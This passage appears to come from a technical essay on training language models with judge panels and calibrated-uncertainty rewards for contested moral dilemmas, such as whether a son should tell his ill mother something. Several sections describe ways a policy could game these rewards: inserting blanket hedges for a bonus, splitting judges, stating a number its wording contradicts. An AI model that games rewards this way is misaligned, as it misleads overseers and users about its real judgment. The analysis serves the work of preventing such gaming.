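With k = 0.5, the reasoned leaning scores 0.63, the survey 0.60, and the firm "tell her" answer 0.50. In the inheritance case, the firm condemnation scores 0.56 and the survey 0.40. These scores are invented. A real panel would need its own value of k, tested on both contested and settled cases.

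### Voting among moral theories

Taking the mean also assumes that the judges use the same scale. If one judge's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's only from 0.5 to 0.6, the first judge will decide most rankings. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) studied this problem with moral theories in place of judges. Its agents faced simple simulated trolley problems, where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes.

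Each theory has a credence, meaning the degree of belief that it is correct, and gives each action a score. The simplest rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, is a weighted mean:

reward = credence₁ × score₁ + credence₂ × score₂ + …

Multiplying one theory's scores by a million doesn't change which actions it prefers, but it lets that theory dominate the sum. Utilitarianism and deontology may have no common unit that would prevent this. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore start from the principle of proportional say, that a theory's influence should depend on its credence, not its scale. They tested two voting rules based on this principle.

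In Nash voting, each theory has a budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and learns to spend it to its own advantage. In variance voting, a theory can't vote tactically, because a formula turns its scores into votes:

vote = (score − theory's mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the theory's scores

In one of their problems, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Here are the two theories' scores if doing nothing would harm five people.

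| | Push the man | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Total under variance voting, equal credences | −0.20 | +0.39 | −0.20 |

Variance voting selects diverting the trolley, a compromise that is neither theory's first choice but is acceptable under both. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence used its whole voting budget on its favourite action and won outright, so the agents almost never diverted the trolley. In single decisions, the result of Nash voting also did not depend on how many people were in danger.

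Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that adding an option neither theory would choose can change the decision. In a simpler problem, an agent has credences of 60 per cent in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in deontology. It can divert the trolley towards one person, which both theories score at −1, or let it hit five people, which utilitarianism scores at −5 and deontology at 0. Variance voting diverts the trolley. But adding a doomsday option that harms a huge number of people, scored −300 by utilitarianism and −10 by deontology, stretches the utilitarian scale so far that the gap between −1 and −5 almost disappears. Doing nothing then wins by 0.74 to 0.67.

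The same could happen in training if a developer rescales each judge's scores within a group of sixteen answers, because one absurd answer can change the order of the other fifteen. Ecoffet and Lehman average each theory's variance over all the situations an agent meets, and a developer could likewise rescale each judge's scores over many dilemmas. That would reduce the effect of a single bad answer, though not eliminate it. It would also keep a judge's influence small on dilemmas where it scores the answers similarly.

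Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem explains why choosing a rule involves a trade-off. A reasonable rule would never choose an option when every theory ranks a particular alternative higher, and its result wouldn't change when an option that no theory favors is added. Arrow proved that a rule using only each theory's ranking can meet both conditions in every case only if one theory's ranking always determines the result. A plain mean of judges' scores avoids this limit by assuming that 0.9 from one judge means the same as 0.9 from another.

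### How many opinions does a panel contain?

Averaging helps less when judges make the same mistakes. Suppose every judge's errors vary by the same amount, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The average of n judges is then as noisy as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys can be used to estimate how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. Nine judges whose errors have a correlation, r, of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent judges. Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is about 1.7 here.

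Kohli measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and disagreeing with the majority of 100 people counted as an error. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with leading commercial ones on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and prompts on product labels for online shops.

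| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli | 9 models, preferred answers | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same three, safety questions | 0.60 | 1.4 |
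| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

If Kohli's nine judges had made independent errors on the sentence pairs, their majority vote should have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the shortfall. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

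Evidence is mixed on whether using judges from different companies makes their errors less correlated. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

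Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. Errors of leading and small models correlated at only 0.07, and a panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok alone. The small models picked the better answer only about two thirds of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. Judges that often guess will make independent errors, so independence is of little use unless the judges are also accurate.

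All these measurements rely on a reference answer, which a contested dilemma lacks. Even in Kohli's data, some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings that several models share. For the son's question, the nearest equivalent to a shared error is a shared moral leaning. If every judge gives "tell her" an extra 0.1, the mean of a thousand judges will still include the full 0.1.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on whether different models give similar answers to open questions. The study gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and measured how close in meaning their answers were. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

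Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The shared request does not explain all of the similarity, since pairs above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas. In their own sample from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors for time included a river.

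Text similarity is a poor measure of whether judges reach the same moral verdict. In a dilemma about whether to tell a mother something, for example, the arguments for telling her and for staying silent would share most of their vocabulary. A developer can check a panel more directly by asking each judge for a verdict on a few hundred dilemmas and counting how often they all agree. If the judges nearly always agree where thoughtful people split, adding more judges of that kind won't help.

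### Disagreement as a signal

A panel can also help identify contested cases. If judges split over the son's original question but agree about the inheritance plan, the developer could reward openness on the question and a clear verdict on the plan.

The judges should give their verdicts on the dilemma before training starts. If the developer instead measured disagreement over the policy's answers, the policy could write answers that divide the judges and earn a reward for vagueness. Each judge should also answer several times, so that the developer can tell moral disagreement from random variation.

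Kohli's results suggest that disagreement among AI judges is a real but weak signal of disagreement among people. Disagreement among the nine judges had a correlation of 0.30 with disagreement among the 100 people. When the judges were unanimous, they matched the human majority 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent when at least one dissented. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never all differ from the human majority together, but these judges did so on 9.1 per cent of unanimous items. A false consensus on a moral question would be harmful because training would then reward firm verdicts on a dilemma that people still dispute.

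Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, then compared the average ratings with scores from AI judges and reward models. The scores tracked human opinion less well on answers that divided the raters and on answers that people rated about equally. Some of that drop would occur with any judge, since items with similar true scores are harder to rank, but those are the comparisons that matter most on contested dilemmas.

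### Do judges mark down uncertain wording?

A bias that all the judges share could undermine a carefully balanced panel. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether judges penalise phrases such as "I'm not sure". It added confident or uncertain phrases to answers to factual questions, without changing the facts, and then asked five models to mark the answers against a reference solution.

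Most of the judges penalised both confident and uncertain phrases, but uncertain ones more. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0 per cent of correct answers in their plain form, 90.1 per cent with confident phrases and only 47.8 per cent with uncertain ones. It also rejected wrong answers much more reliably when they sounded unsure, so it was apparently treating doubt as a sign of error. Llama 3 70B was far less sensitive, dropping from 94.8 to 91.8 per cent. Human judges marked the content and ignored the phrasing. When judges compared answers from a stronger and a weaker model, adding uncertain phrases to the stronger model's answers switched more than 30 per cent of preferences to the weaker one.

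These models are now old, and the effect was smaller in larger ones, so current judges may do better. Dilemmas also differ from factual questions, since doubt adds nothing to a correct date but may be the most accurate part of an answer about what the son should do. Still, the judge in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' tournament tended to reward words of obligation, which suggests that wording can influence moral comparisons too.

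Even a slight bias against hesitant wording could change which answer is rewarded. In the balanced panel of one consequence-minded and one duty-minded judge, the open answer led by 0.60 to 0.55. If both judges deduct 0.06 for hesitant wording, its score falls to 0.54. Its advantage in the group of three answers then drops from +1.41 to −1.41, and the advantages of both firm verdicts rise. Adding a third judge with the same bias wouldn't restore the lead. Using the lowest judge's score instead of the average is more robust here, since 0.54 is still well above the 0.2 that each firm verdict gets from the judge who opposes it.

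Before training, developers can test whether AI judges favor firm answers by showing them a firm and a tentative version of each answer, with the same reasons in both. A good judge shouldn't prefer the firm version on contested dilemmas. It should prefer it on settled cases, such as whether a son may deceive his mother for money, because a model that is unsure about such a case has misjudged it.

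### When judges talk to each other

Discussion could help if one judge notices something the others missed, such as the mother's old request. But it can lead judges to agree for worse reasons. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 personal conflicts from Reddit, chosen because commenters disagreed about them. In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds.

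| Pair | Disagreed at first | Still disagreed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 33.9% | 9.4% |
| Claude and Gemini | 47.0% | 11.5% |
| GPT and Gemini | 46.4% | 17.4% |

The discussions removed most of the disagreement among the models on cases where people remained divided, even though the instructions told the models not to change their verdicts just to reach consensus. A developer who measured disagreement only after the discussions would wrongly classify many of these conflicts as settled.

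GPT changed its first verdict in at most 3.1 per cent of debates, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. This difference therefore affected the joint verdicts. GPT had initially cleared the narrator in about four fifths of cases, compared with just over half for the other two, so a panel that included GPT would tend to move towards clearing the narrator.

The pattern changed when the models spoke in turn. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90 per cent of its debates with GPT ended in agreement in the first round, compared with about 40 per cent when GPT spoke first. In the researchers' statistical model, each verdict that GPT had just read multiplied its odds of giving the same verdict by about 9, while Claude's odds hardly changed. If such a panel's scores were used as rewards, the speaking order would influence what the policy learned about blame.

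Discussion can shift verdicts even when the judges are identical. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), two or three copies of a model discussed dilemmas for six rounds and rated how acceptable an action was. When the action directly harmed one person to help several, groups gave higher ratings than single models, with about 1.8 times the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale. All six models showed this shift, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the action caused harm indirectly, such as by flipping a switch.

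The copies had no outside information to share, so the discussion itself changed the result. A developer can't assume that a panel will reach the average of its members' private views after discussion. In this case, the panel would train the policy to be more utilitarian than any of its members would have alone.

Models can also become more confident as they debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy motions among ten models. After each speech, the models privately estimated their chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9 per cent at the start to 83.3 per cent at the end. In 61.7 per cent of debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75 per cent or more, although only one could win. When copies of the same model debated each other and were told that their chances were exactly even, their average estimate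 still rose from 50 to 57.1 per cent.

These models were debating assigned sides, so their confidence about winning isn't the same as a judge's confidence in a moral verdict. The result is most relevant to panels where each judge has to defend an assigned theory. The instructions also matter. For instance, the debate prompt in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) required models to strengthen their case "without conceding to the opposing side". Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite that paper as part of the evidence that models take firmer stances on questions without a consensus when prompted to act as judges or debaters.

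A safer procedure would first collect each judge's score privately. The judges could then share the considerations they had identified, but not their verdicts, and score again. If a score changed a lot between rounds, the developer could check whether a new reason or conformity had caused the change.

### Who chooses the judges?

Choosing and weighting the judges is itself a moral decision. In the example with three judges, including a second consequence-minded judge had almost the same effect as writing "tell her" into an answer key. Ecoffet and Lehman leave the credences to the system's designer or to a survey of the people affected. A survey involves more people in the decision, but it gives popular theories more influence whether or not the arguments for them are better.

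One partial remedy is to weight theories instead of judges. The two consequence-minded judges would share half the total weight, and the duty-minded judge would have the other half. The open answer would then lead again, 0.60 to 0.55, and a developer could not change the result by adding copies of one view. But someone still has to decide which views count as separate theories. The winner could depend on whether a developer treats care ethics as a third theory or as a version of one of the first two.

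The choice of judges also affects which disagreements are visible. If a family takes for granted that a son should shield his mother from the truth, no judge on the panel might share its view. Taking the minimum score wouldn't protect that family, since it only accounts for the views of judges on the panel. If all the judges favoured telling her the truth, the question would appear settled.

Every reward in this field involves a choice of this kind, including a checklist or a single judge's rating, but a panel makes part of the choice easy to inspect. A developer can publish the judges and their weights, then rescore the same answers with other reasonable weights. If the highest-scoring answer to the son's question changes when one judge's weight moves from a third to a half, the developer's choice of weights determines what the policy learns, and there is little reason to train the policy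 towards a firm verdict.

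## Rewarding calibrated uncertainty

A developer can see from a panel's disagreement that a dilemma is contested, but the policy still has to learn how much doubt to express about it. An obvious way to teach this is to have the policy state its confidence and then score that statement. Weather forecasters already work under such a rule. A forecaster is calibrated if, when they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 70 per cent of them.

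Checking calibration requires comparing stated confidence with what turned out to be true, such as whether it rained after a forecast of rain. If a model is 70 per cent sure that a son should tell his mother the truth, nothing that happens later settles whether he should have. Whether she is grateful or devastated, people could still disagree about what he owed her. A developer who wants to score the model's confidence therefore needs a substitute for the right answer.

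### What could stand in for the right answer?

There are four main candidates, and the choice changes what a stated probability means.

| Target | What "60 per cent for telling her" means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of human verdicts | Six people in ten would tell her | Whether they are right |
| Probabilities over moral theories | The theories that favour telling her have a combined probability of 60 per cent | Where those probabilities come from |
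| Facts inside the dilemma | There is a 60 per cent chance that she now wants to know | How much her wish should count |
| Later judgment | There is a 60 per cent chance that someone who has heard the best case for each side would tell her | Whether good reasons or good rhetoric persuaded them |

Human verdicts are the easiest to collect. *MM-SCALE* (2026) has models rate how acceptable an action is in an illustrated scenario, and measures their calibration against the average human rating. Annotators changed only 6.9 per cent of the 5,284 ratings they rechecked, which suggests the ratings are fairly stable. But a popular verdict can still be wrong, as the past acceptance of slavery shows. People can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, so *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares models with people on the principles they select as well as on their verdicts.

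Assigning probabilities to moral theories avoids the appeal to popularity, but the probabilities can't be scored against an outcome because nobody can observe whether a theory such as utilitarianism is true. They may also be unnecessary. Dargasz points out that people often make competent moral decisions without knowing which theory is correct, by weighing the particular reasons relevant to the case.

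*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) separates uncertainty about outcomes from uncertainty about moral theories, and a developer can score the first kind in the usual way. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) shows how different the two can be. Three annotators read 100 dilemmas along with the consequences of each action. They agreed almost perfectly on what would benefit the person described (kappa 0.92, where 1 is perfect), but much less on which action was preferable (0.32 to 0.36). A model could therefore learn calibration on questions such as how often patients who once refused bad news later ask for it. That would help with the son's question, though it wouldn't tell the model what to do if his mother still refuses.

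Later judgment supplies an outcome to predict. A developer can ask people for a verdict after they have read strong arguments on both sides, then score the model's prediction of that verdict. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tried something related with nine people and dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each person spent about 18 minutes in a structured dialogue about their values before labelling 50 examples. Reward models built from these dialogues predicted the labels with 65 per cent accuracy, compared with 53 per cent for a baseline. The sample is tiny, and the result shows that reflection made people's judgments easier to predict, not that it made them wiser. If the policy writes the arguments, it could also raise its score by persuading people of whatever it predicted.

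Most of the available data concerns the spread of human verdicts. A developer can use that spread to estimate how contested a dilemma is without trusting it to show which side is right, for which it is a weaker guide.

### Scoring a stated probability

A proper scoring rule is a score for stated probabilities that is best, on average, when the speaker reports what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950:

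loss = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For the son's question, a developer could pick a person at random from a survey and set the outcome to 1 if that person would tell the mother. If a share p of people would tell her and the model states a probability q, the average loss is:

average loss = p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

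The first term on the right depends only on how divided people are, so the model can't change it. The second is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction, so the model does best under this rule by reporting its honest estimate of p. The table shows the average loss for a contested case, where people split 60 to 40, and a settled case, where they split 98 to 2.

| Stated probability | Loss, contested case | Loss, settled case |
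|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The rule penalizes certainty on the contested case, where a stated 1.0 loses 0.40. But a stated 0.6 beats a stated 0.5 by only 0.01, so a reasoned leaning scores barely better than no leaning. The difference is small because the loss grows with the square of the error, and an error of 0.1 squared is 0.01.

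A simpler reward would skip the probabilities and give the policy 1 point whenever its verdict matches that of a randomly chosen person. This looks as though it would teach the policy to reflect the split, but it doesn't. If the policy recommends telling her with probability r, its average reward is:

average reward = 0.6 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.4 + 0.2 × r

A policy that mirrors the public by recommending telling her in 60 per cent of its answers earns an average reward of 0.52. One that always recommends telling her earns 0.60, the maximum. Sampling the human verdicts doesn't change the best policy, which is always to give the majority's answer.

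### How GRPO can reverse the rule

A proper scoring rule can stop working when a developer uses it as the reward in GRPO. Suppose that eight of sixteen answers to the son's question give a probability of 0.5 that a person would tell the mother, eight give 1.0, and the developer scores them all against the verdict of one randomly chosen person. The 0.5 answers lose 0.25 whatever the verdict. The 1.0 answers lose nothing if that person would tell the mother and lose 1 if not. Answering 1.0 therefore scores 0.25 better than answering 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 worse in the second, so it scores worse on average if 60% of people would tell her.

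But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes both gaps the same size. The certain answers get an advantage of +1 in 60 per cent of cases and −1 in the other 40 per cent, for an average of +0.2. Training would push the policy towards certainty even though certainty has the worse Brier score.

The developer can omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as leave-one-out methods do, or score each answer against the whole survey instead of one person. With the second option, the certain answers lose 0.40 every time and the others lose 0.25, so the certain answers always get a negative advantage. When a group is split between answers of 0.5 and 0.6, GRPO's rescaling helps, because it turns the 0.01 difference in score that favors 0.6 into a full-sized advantage.

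That push is only as reliable as the survey. If the true split is 60–40 and the developer asks 32 people, the measured share will be closer to 50% than to 60% in roughly one survey out of four. Training would then favour answers near 50–50 on that dilemma. These errors partly cancel over many dilemmas, but a developer with a fixed budget may still do better to ask more people about fewer dilemmas.

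### Calibration rewards on questions with answers

The clearest evidence that such rewards can work comes from questions where the answer is known. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer, analyse its own uncertainty and state its confidence q. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is:

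reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correctness term removes the incentive to avoid the Brier penalty by giving an answer the model knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the average reward is p². An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong one given with zero confidence earns 0.

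Some proper scoring rules lack this property. With the logarithmic score, another common choice, the same honest answer would average about −0.07, which is lower than the score for the deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works when the scoring rule is suitably scaled and bounded, meaning that the penalty for any single mistake has a limit.

They trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups.

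| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The calibration reward removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary training worsened calibration, while RLCR halved the calibration error the model had before either kind of training. Most of the improvement came from the reward itself, since prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

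A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell easy questions from hard ones. A model that was right 62 per cent of the time and always stated 62 per cent confidence would have no calibration error. Its average Brier loss would be about 0.235, only modestly worse than the RLCR model's 0.21. For moral dilemmas, the equivalent would be a policy that states 60–40 every time because that is the average split in its training data. Damani and colleagues found that the trained model could still state high confidence in answers that contradict each other. A follow-up, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same combination of correctness and Brier score but uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as at the end. Like RLCR, it requires known answers.

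A developer could adapt the formula to the son's question by replacing "correct" with "matches a randomly chosen person". If 60% of people favor telling her, a policy that recommends telling her with a stated confidence of 0.6 would average 0.36. Recommending silence with an accurate confidence of 0.4 would average 0.16, and recommending disclosure with certainty would average 0.20. The highest-scoring answer leans one way and states its confidence accurately, which is close to what a developer would want. But it always leans toward the majority's view, so a policy with a better argument for silence would learn to drop that argument.

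### Covering several views

Some researchers reward an answer for representing several views rather than for stating a probability. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) scores an answer on how many perspectives from a human reference set it covers, and on whether those perspectives are distinct. Coverage counts five times as much as uniqueness. Without the uniqueness term, coverage stayed high, but the answers repeated themselves much more. This method puts the variety inside each answer, unlike the diversity-seeking algorithms that spread probability over many texts.

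It suits a user who wants to know what people think. For a user who wants advice, though, the reward as described would still give the survey a high score, because the survey covers the mother's wish and her interest in planning, even though it doesn't weigh them. An answer that covers the same perspectives and also leans toward a view would earn nothing extra for doing so. If the reference set includes the son's financial interests as a perspective, the answer on the inheritance plan would be rewarded for presenting them.

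*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes AMULED, a method that uses moral theories to train an agent in simple games. GPT-4o-mini evaluates the possible actions from five moral viewpoints, including care ethics and social justice, and assigns each action a degree of belief. AMULED merges the five sets of beliefs into one reward for each action, and a penalty keeps the agent close to the policy that already performs its main task. In one game, a robot crosses a room of babies to fetch milk. According to Dubey's later summary of the results, the method led the robot to soothe 63.1 per cent more crying babies and wake 60.3 per cent fewer sleeping ones, on a path 5.1 per cent longer.

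This is good evidence that feedback from a language model can replace a handwritten ethical reward. It is weaker evidence about moral uncertainty, because few people would dispute that a robot should avoid waking babies.

The merging method also has features that would matter for a contested dilemma. It comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors, and it gives less weight to a source that conflicts with the others. A sensor that disagrees with four others is probably faulty, but a moral view that disagrees with four others may be the one that has noticed something. The last step, Dempster's rule, multiplies the beliefs together and rescales them. If all five viewpoints leaned 60–40 towards telling the mother, the merged belief would be:

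0.6⁵ ÷ (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵) = 0.88

Multiplying beliefs makes sense for independent witnesses, because their agreement is extra evidence. Five moral theories judging the same facts aren't independent in that way, and a plain average would have left the belief at 0.6. The voting rules that Ecoffet and Lehman tested don't multiply beliefs, but they too select actions and don't train an agent to express doubt.

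### Who gets the kidney?

A developer who wants to reward calibrated doubt should know how much doubt models already express. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models from 2024 and 2025 with human participants in earlier studies. Each question describes two patients who need the only available kidney. In the main set of 14 questions, the patients differ in age, drinking habits or number of dependents.

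People chose against the majority 17.3 per cent of the time. Each model answered the whole set 60 times, and the models' rates ranged from 0.2 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) to 6.2 per cent (Claude 3.5 Haiku). In another set of questions, the models matched people closely when one patient had every advantage. When each patient had some of the advantages, most models often disagreed with the choice most people made.

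The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across nearly all the questions, while the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

The models' choices vary much less than people's, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models are overconfident. A doctor who slightly favours the younger patient might give that answer 60 times in a row. The format didn't let respondents say "I lean towards Patient A", so it couldn't distinguish a narrow preference from a strong one. The coin flip comes closer to measuring doubt, so the gap between people and models there is harder to attribute to narrow preferences applied consistently.

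Human indecision is also a questionable target. People's indecision was spread fairly evenly over the questions, but it should have been concentrated on the close cases if they flipped coins because the reasons were evenly balanced. In *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini, who led the study, says that people may express indecision "because they don't want to accept agency". A reward for copying them might teach a policy to avoid responsibility, which is closer to the refusal than to calibrated openness.

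Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, using ordinary training on examples without a reward. With the coin available, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at predicting new decisions by the same people from 45 to 66 per cent. None of the four models had flipped a coin before fine-tuning, but afterwards they often did. Over 60 per cent of their coin flips were on questions where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip on over 75 per cent of the questions where the person had.

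The researchers' test can't show whether fine-tuning added indecision in the wrong places, as they conclude, because a perfectly calibrated model could get similar figures. Suppose that on each question 30 per cent of people would flip a coin, and the model also does so 30 per cent of the time. Because the model has no information about which person it is predicting, about 70 per cent of its coin flips would fall where the person chose a patient, and it would miss about 70 per cent of the human ones. A fairer test would put each question to many people and compare their rate of coin flips with the model's.

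### Where people disagree most

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum on personal conflicts, with an average of 32 human judgments each on whether the writer's behaviour was acceptable. They asked each model for as many judgments as people had given. The gap is the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable.

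The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for Claude models and 0.22 for a panel of different models. It was small where nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for GPT models where people split almost evenly. In those cases, the GPT models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable".

This pattern is partly arithmetic. A model that always sided with the majority would have a gap of 0.05 when 95 per cent of people agreed and 0.45 when 55 per cent did, so its agreement with people would fall as they became more divided. Chance also accounts for some of the gap. With 32 judgments from the model and 32 from people, a model whose true rate matched people's exactly would still show an average gap of about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma. Even allowing for both effects, the models' verdicts are much too uniform on contested cases, where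 people are most likely to want advice.

The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in each explanation into 60 groups. The ten most common made up 81.6 per cent of the values in the models' explanations, but 35.2 per cent of those in people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' values and 5.5 per cent of people's. A model that relies this heavily on autonomy might answer the son's question mainly in terms of the mother's right to decide, with little about how the secret affects the family.

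The researchers reduced the gap without training. They sampled values people tend to raise on a given topic and added them to the prompt, which improved agreement with human verdicts by 64.3 per cent. Models can therefore produce a wider range of judgments when prompted to, much as small models could list more considerations in a rubric than they included in their answers.

*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence more directly, using the probabilities that 32 open models gave to each option in dilemmas about self-driving cars. Confidence varied more between models than between moral questions. People strongly prefer to save more lives but are unsure whether a car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both questions, so their confidence depended more on the model than on the strength of the reasons.

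Kwon and colleagues then randomly disabled parts of the models' attention, the mechanism that relates words to one another. At the higher of two settings, this moved 24 of the 32 models closer to average human preferences. Kwon and colleagues present it as a way to reduce overconfidence, but the models' average uncertainty about individual scenarios hardly changed. Instead, the models chose more evenly between the options labelled "1" and "2" overall, and their choices depended more on the scenario. The noise may simply have weakened a tendency to pick the same label, which would be useful but wouldn't teach a model which dilemmas are closely balanced.

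### How a reward for openness produces hedging

If a model is overconfident, a developer might add a bonus for admitting doubt. The easiest way for the policy to get the bonus is to write "I may be wrong about this" in every answer, regardless of the dilemma. This is reward hacking, and GRPO makes it hard to undo because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Once every answer in a group contains the phrase, they all get the bonus and it no longer affects their advantages. Unless another part of the reward penalises the phrase, nothing pushes the policy to remove it.

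A proper scoring rule resists this better than a bonus for wording, but it has a similar weakness if all the training dilemmas are contested. Suppose people split between 55–45 and 65–35 on each of them. A policy that always states 0.5 would lose at most about 0.02 more than one that matched every split exactly, so it could learn to give that answer regardless of the question.

Mixing in settled cases makes that habit expensive. The table compares three habits, using the losses from the earlier table.

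| Habit | Contested case | Settled case | Half contested | 80 per cent contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always states 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always certain of the majority view | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| States the true split | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Tracking the true split scores best in any mixture of contested and uncontested cases. But a weak policy may not be able to tell the two apart at first. For such a policy, always being certain scores higher than always hedging when half the cases are contested, but hedging scores higher when more than about 61 per cent are. A developer who sees a policy become dogmatic or evasive early in training could adjust the proportions.

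The settled cases also have to resemble the contested ones. If every settled case is about theft and every contested one is about illness, the policy can learn to be firm about theft and vague about illness. The son's original question and the inheritance version make a better pair because they are worded almost identically, except for one fact that changes how firm the answer should be.

### Making doubt costly to fake

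A developer can also require each answer to include a recommendation and its strength. The survey would then have to take a position, though it could favour neither side, which the scoring rule would treat as 0.5. However, the stated strength may not match the advice. A policy could state 0.6 to satisfy the rule and then write "you must tell her", and the son would probably remember the sentence. To prevent this, a judge could read the text with the number removed and estimate how strongly it recommends telling her. The developer would deduct the difference between the estimate and the stated strength from the reward. Some judges are biased against uncertain wording, so the developer should first check their estimates against those of human readers.

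A reward for stating what would change the recommendation is harder to game, because a developer can test the stated condition. The advice in the reasoned leaning is that the son should leave the subject alone if his mother turned it away. The developer can add that fact to the prompt, ask again, and give the reward only if the recommendation drops, for example from 0.6 to 0.3, rather than staying at 0.6.

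A policy could exploit this test in two ways. It might name a condition that could never arise, such as the son's mother not being ill, so the reward should count only things that the son could find out. It might also learn to change its recommendation whenever the prompt contains something new. The developer therefore needs control versions that add irrelevant details, such as the name of the hospital, and should check that the recommendation stays the same.

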